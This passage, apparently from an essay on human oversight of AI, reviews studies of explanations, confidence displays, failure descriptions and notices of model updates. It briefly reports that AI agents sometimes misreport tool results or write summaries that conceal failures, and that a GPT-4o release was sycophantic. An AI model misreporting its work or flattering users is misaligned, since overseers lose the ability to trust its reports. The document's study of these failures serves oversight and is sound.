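Explanations helped more clearly in Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. In five experiments with 731 people, an AI suggested which of four exits led out of a maze, and was right 80% of the time. The explanation highlighted the AI's route, which passed through a wall when the AI was wrong. People accepted fewer wrong answers with the explanation in the largest mazes, but about equally many with or without it in small and medium ones. Explanations also worked better when they were easier to check, and people accepted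 fewer wrong answers when correct answers paid more.

Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit. Following a highlighted line through a huge maze is much easier than solving the maze, but checking highlighted words in a beer review takes about as much effort as reading the review. A doctor could quickly check the claim that a patient had no recent admissions, but not a chart of how a network weighted 200 variables.

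The mazes were a favorable test of explanations in one respect, because the highlighted route always exposed the error. Many real explanations come from a second program that only approximates how the first reached its answer. Hatherley cites research in which such programs produced reassuring explanations for untrained models.

Newer results are also mixed. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) tested counterfactual explanations, which tell the user how a case would have to differ for the system to answer differently. These explanations improved people's understanding of the model when they gave a range of values, but not when they gave a single value. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), one group that saw explanations switched from their first choice to the AI's answer 76.7% of the time when the AI was right and 73.3% of the time when it was wrong, so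 the explanations barely helped them tell good advice from bad.

*CRiDiT* (2026) describes a system that tracks, during use, whether people's trust in an AI matches its trustworthiness. Explanations that added context raised people's trust in seven of ten cases. In four of the ten, people already trusted the AI too much, and the explanation reduced the mismatch only once. When the AI got worse, people often did not lower their trust. The counts are tiny, but they are consistent with the larger studies.

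Most of these participants were in the loop. Operators on the loop would find it even easier to leave an explanation unopened, because they aren't asked to decide anything.

### Displays of state and plans

A confidence score is the simplest display of a system's state, and it has a better record than explanations. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), showing people the model's confidence led them to adjust their trust from case to case, but showing them explanations did not. Neither display made the final decisions significantly more accurate.

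The review-reading experiment suggests why knowing the AI's confidence can help. The AI made eight errors in 50 beer reviews and eight in 50 book reviews. In each set, seven of the eight were in the half where it was least confident, so a person could find nearly all the errors by checking half the reviews. But the network's raw confidence scores were misleading, and the researchers had to correct them using separate data. A developer would need to check that correction after each update. Sheng and Lu also found, on programming problems, that confidence is a weak guide to some of the errors an update introduces.

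Some displays also show what a system plans to do. In 2016 Joseph Mercado and colleagues had people direct unmanned vehicles with a software agent that recommended two plans for each mission and marked one as preferred. The preferred plan was wrong in three missions out of eight because the agent lacked outside information, such as the commander's intent. People made better choices when the display added the agent's reasoning, and better still when it also showed projected outcomes and uncertainty, with no increase in workload. This is good evidence that a plan display can help someone who has time to compare two options and has information the agent lacks.

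Plans are harder to use with today's AI agents, which produce them faster than users can read. Mitchell and colleagues add that agents sometimes misreport what a tool returned or write summaries that conceal a failure. An agent's display is less trustworthy than a gauge because its text comes from the same model that may be failing. Users would do better to check an agent's plan against an independent record, such as a list of the files the agent changed.

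### Descriptions of where the system fails

Cabrera and colleagues tested "behaviour descriptions", short statements of how well an AI performs on a particular kind of case. They asked 225 participants to spot fake hotel reviews, label satellite images or identify birds, working alone, with an AI, or with an AI and descriptions. Each person saw 20 ordinary cases and two groups of five problem cases. The AI was right on 19 of the ordinary cases, but on only two cases in one problem group and one in the other. The descriptions appeared only on the ten problem cases.

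| Task | Accuracy with AI and descriptions, compared with no AI | Compared with AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews | Significantly higher | No significant difference |
| Satellite images | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Birds | Significantly higher | No significant difference overall |

The descriptions helped most clearly with two similar kinds of woodpecker that the AI often confused. People who saw only the AI's answers did worse on these birds than people with no AI, and adding the descriptions eliminated that gap. With satellite images, people were already right about 90% of the time and needed no help.

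The fake reviews show how hard it is to use a description. The AI was right about only one in five reviews with more than three exclamation marks, and the description on each of these reviews gave the AI's low accuracy. There were only two possible answers, so participants could have been right four times in five by always choosing the opposite of the AI's answer. Yet the descriptions did not significantly improve participants' accuracy on these reviews. Participants apparently needed to be told what to do as well as how often the AI failed.

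Cabrera and colleagues suggest issuing new descriptions with each update, which is sensible but untested. They think that warnings about some cases led people to rely more on the AI in the others, though in those other cases the difference from the AI-only group was not statistically significant. If an update changed which cases the AI got wrong but the warnings stayed the same, they could do harm by leading people to rely more on the AI in cases it now gets wrong.

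### Explaining the difference between two versions

An ordinary explanation covers only the current version. Hatherley therefore proposes *bi-factual explanations*, which compare two things that actually happened. The doctor could ask why last month's version put one elderly patient on the list but this month's version left off another just like her. A useful answer might be that the new version gives less weight to earlier admissions.

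Researchers have done little work on explanations of how a model has changed, and Hatherley expects them to share the faults of ordinary explanations. They would approximate the change in the model's reasoning, could make a bad change sound sensible, and would give a busy doctor more to read.

Hatherley's other proposal is *dynamic model reporting*, in which developers revise a system's documentation after every update. They could issue an "update card" listing changes in performance, training data, known biases and the error boundary. A doctor could also learn from the card whether the system now diagnoses a disease more readily. Hatherley concedes that this would be impractical for a system updated every other day. A card also describes the model in general, so it may not help a doctor understand why one patient's result changed.

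Hatherley thinks interpretable models, which are simple enough for people to follow, may often be the best choice for high-stakes decisions until better methods exist. They would make updates easier to describe. The developer of the apartment model could just announce that a bathroom now adds $300,000 instead of $350,000. But seeing how this interpretable model worked made people worse at catching its largest errors. Interpretable models may therefore help the person who writes the notice more than the person who uses the system.

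### Deciding which changes to disclose

Ferrario and Hatherley try to find a middle course between announcing every change and announcing none. They focus on changes that the rules permit but that could still mislead a user.

Their scheme starts with a *trustworthiness profile*, a list of qualities the system must have, each with a way to measure it:

P = {(d₁, m₁), …, (dₙ, mₙ)}

d₁ might be accuracy and m₁ the test that measures it. Other entries could cover robustness, security or how well human oversight works. At any time t, the measurements form a list of numbers, m(t).

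A second function sorts these numbers into a few *trustworthiness levels*. In a simple example that measures only accuracy, the boundaries are at 0.68 and 0.9. A system that falls from 0.95 to 0.93 stays at the top level. If it falls below 0.9, it drops a level, and the provider must investigate, restore the old version or seek a new assessment. This way, not every small fluctuation triggers a review.

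Within a level, the provider measures how far each new version has moved from the one it first deployed at time t₀. It tells users about the update at time tᵢ if

Δ(m(t₀), m(tᵢ)) > ε

The distance Δ can be as simple as the sum of the changes in all the measurements, and ε is the threshold.

The readmission system shows why it matters what the provider measures. Suppose 200 in every 1,000 patients are elderly. If the old version made only two of its 50 errors on elderly patients and the new version makes all 20 of its errors on them, errors on elderly patients rise tenfold even though total errors fall.

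| Accuracy for | Old version | New version | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 95% | 98% | 3 |
| Elderly patients | 99% | 90% | 9 |
| Younger patients | 94% | 100% | 6 |

With a threshold of five points, a provider that measured only overall accuracy would not tell the doctor, but one that measured all three would find a distance of 18 points and have to do so. The scheme leaves measurements and thresholds to be justified case by case, so a provider could avoid awkward notices by choosing broad measurements.

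Another weakness of the rule is that two versions can score the same and still fail on different cases, as the two copies of ResNet-152 did. If the profile contained only accuracy, the distance between such versions would be zero. Adding the compatibility score would fix this.

The rule's other weakness is that it compares every new version with the first one. Suppose the hospital uses the new readmission system for a year, the doctor learns how it behaves, and the developer then restores the original. The distance is zero, so the rule requires no notice, even though the doctor's mental model is wrong again. The rule would work better if it measured the distance from the last version that users had time to learn.

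### The stroke example

Ferrario and Hatherley illustrate their scheme with a system that helps emergency doctors decide whether to treat a stroke patient on site, transfer the patient to a specialist centre, or monitor and reassess. After doctors have used it for eight months, new firmware on the hospitals' CT scanners changes the images, so the provider retrains the model on recent cases. Overall performance improves slightly and the system stays at the top level. But it now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients with moderate strokes, and its recommendations in borderline cases change more often.

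If these changes cross the threshold, different people receive different information. Doctors see a banner in the software they already use, with the update's date and the message "Transfer recommendations for patients over 75 may differ from previous behaviour." Tapping the banner opens a summary of which recommendations changed, for whom and in which direction. The managers responsible for the system get a structured report, and auditors get the full record of tests and reasons. The provider can check that the hospital received and acknowledged the notice.

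Without such a system, a junior doctor might not know about the update when making a triage decision four days later. If the patient was wrongly kept for monitoring and then got worse, the provider could show that its system met the rules and the hospital that it had trained its staff, but neither could show that the doctor knew what had changed.

The banner is a good length for an emergency, but it leaves out the most useful fact, the direction of the change. "Now recommends transfer more often for some patients over 75" is about as short and doesn't require a tap. A tired doctor can also dismiss a banner without reading it, and the hospital would then have a record of acknowledgement that makes the doctor look responsible, much as Green warned about human overseers in general. Ferrario and Hatherley leave testing notice designs to future work.

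### What release notes tell operators now

Current practice falls well short of this. Research cited by Hatherley found that developers often don't revise their documentation when they update a model. When OpenAI released a sycophantic version of GPT-4o in April 2025, the release notes described it as more proactive and better at guiding conversations towards productive outcomes. Users could not have learned from this description that they should be more suspicious of the model's praise. OpenAI later admitted that the notes contained too little information and promised to explain known limitations even for small updates.

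System cards, the longer documents that developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish with major models, contain far more test results. But most of these results are averages over a whole test, which can hide losses on particular subjects, as happened with Llama 3.1 and physics. An organisation that uses a model for one kind of work would usually have to run the old and new versions on its own cases to learn what an update means for its staff.

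### Testing notices on people

*Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) comes closest to testing update notices directly. Participants watched a software agent move around a grid, where it gained points for blue and green balls and lost them for red balls and lava. Five times, they corrected its moves and the program then offered a new version that better matched their corrections. The researchers warned all participants that an update could make the agent better or worse.

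One group received only a text notice that the agent had changed. The others watched the old and new versions side by side, on the board they had just corrected, a random board, or the board where the two versions' scores differed most. Seeing the board with the largest score difference significantly improved people's ability to tell whether an update had helped or harmed the agent. People who did not see that board tended to assume that their feedback had improved the agent.

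The group with only a notice could not reject an update, so the study does not show how well a notice alone would help people make that choice. Participants also had reason to expect improvement, because they had supplied the corrections. Still, a demonstration chosen for its contrast worked better than one chosen at random, so developers should not assume that every before-and-after example will work. To choose a contrasting example, they need to know which version behaves better in each case.

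Solomon and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people often kept trusting a system after an update had made it worse. In another study, just telling people that a model had been updated helped restore their trust after it had failed. That is worrying if the update didn't fix the fault.

### Overload and silence

In the box-sorting game, a specific notice of change helps the player more than a vague one. After the update that puts all the AI's errors on boxes where she trusts it, she earns 0.2 cents a box if nobody tells her. If she hears only that the AI has changed, her best option until she relearns where it fails is to accept every answer, which earns 1.0 cent a box. If she hears exactly which boxes it now gets wrong, she earns 3.4 cents a box immediately.

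But if the update was compatible, she would have earned 3.2 cents by ignoring the vague notice. Discarding her old knowledge costs her 2.2 cents a box after a compatible update and gains her 0.8 cents after a badly incompatible one. Discarding it therefore pays only if at least 73% of the updates she hears about are badly incompatible (2.2 / 3.0). Otherwise she is right to ignore vague notices, including notices of badly incompatible updates. A developer who announces every update in general terms teaches users to ignore the announcements.

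A specific notice avoids this problem, and it can appear only on the cases it concerns, as the behaviour descriptions did. The hospital could run the old and new readmission systems together for a few months and mark the patients on whom they disagree. If the old system is wrong about 50 patients in 1,000 and the new one is wrong about 20 different patients, they disagree about 70. The doctor would check 7% of her patients, including all 20 the new system got wrong. She would not need to understand why the system changed, but she would need to judge those 70 patients well and not simply favour the version she was used to. The comparison would miss any error that both versions make. It would also become less useful as the hospital's patients changed and the old version got worse, because more of the marked patients would be the old version's mistakes.
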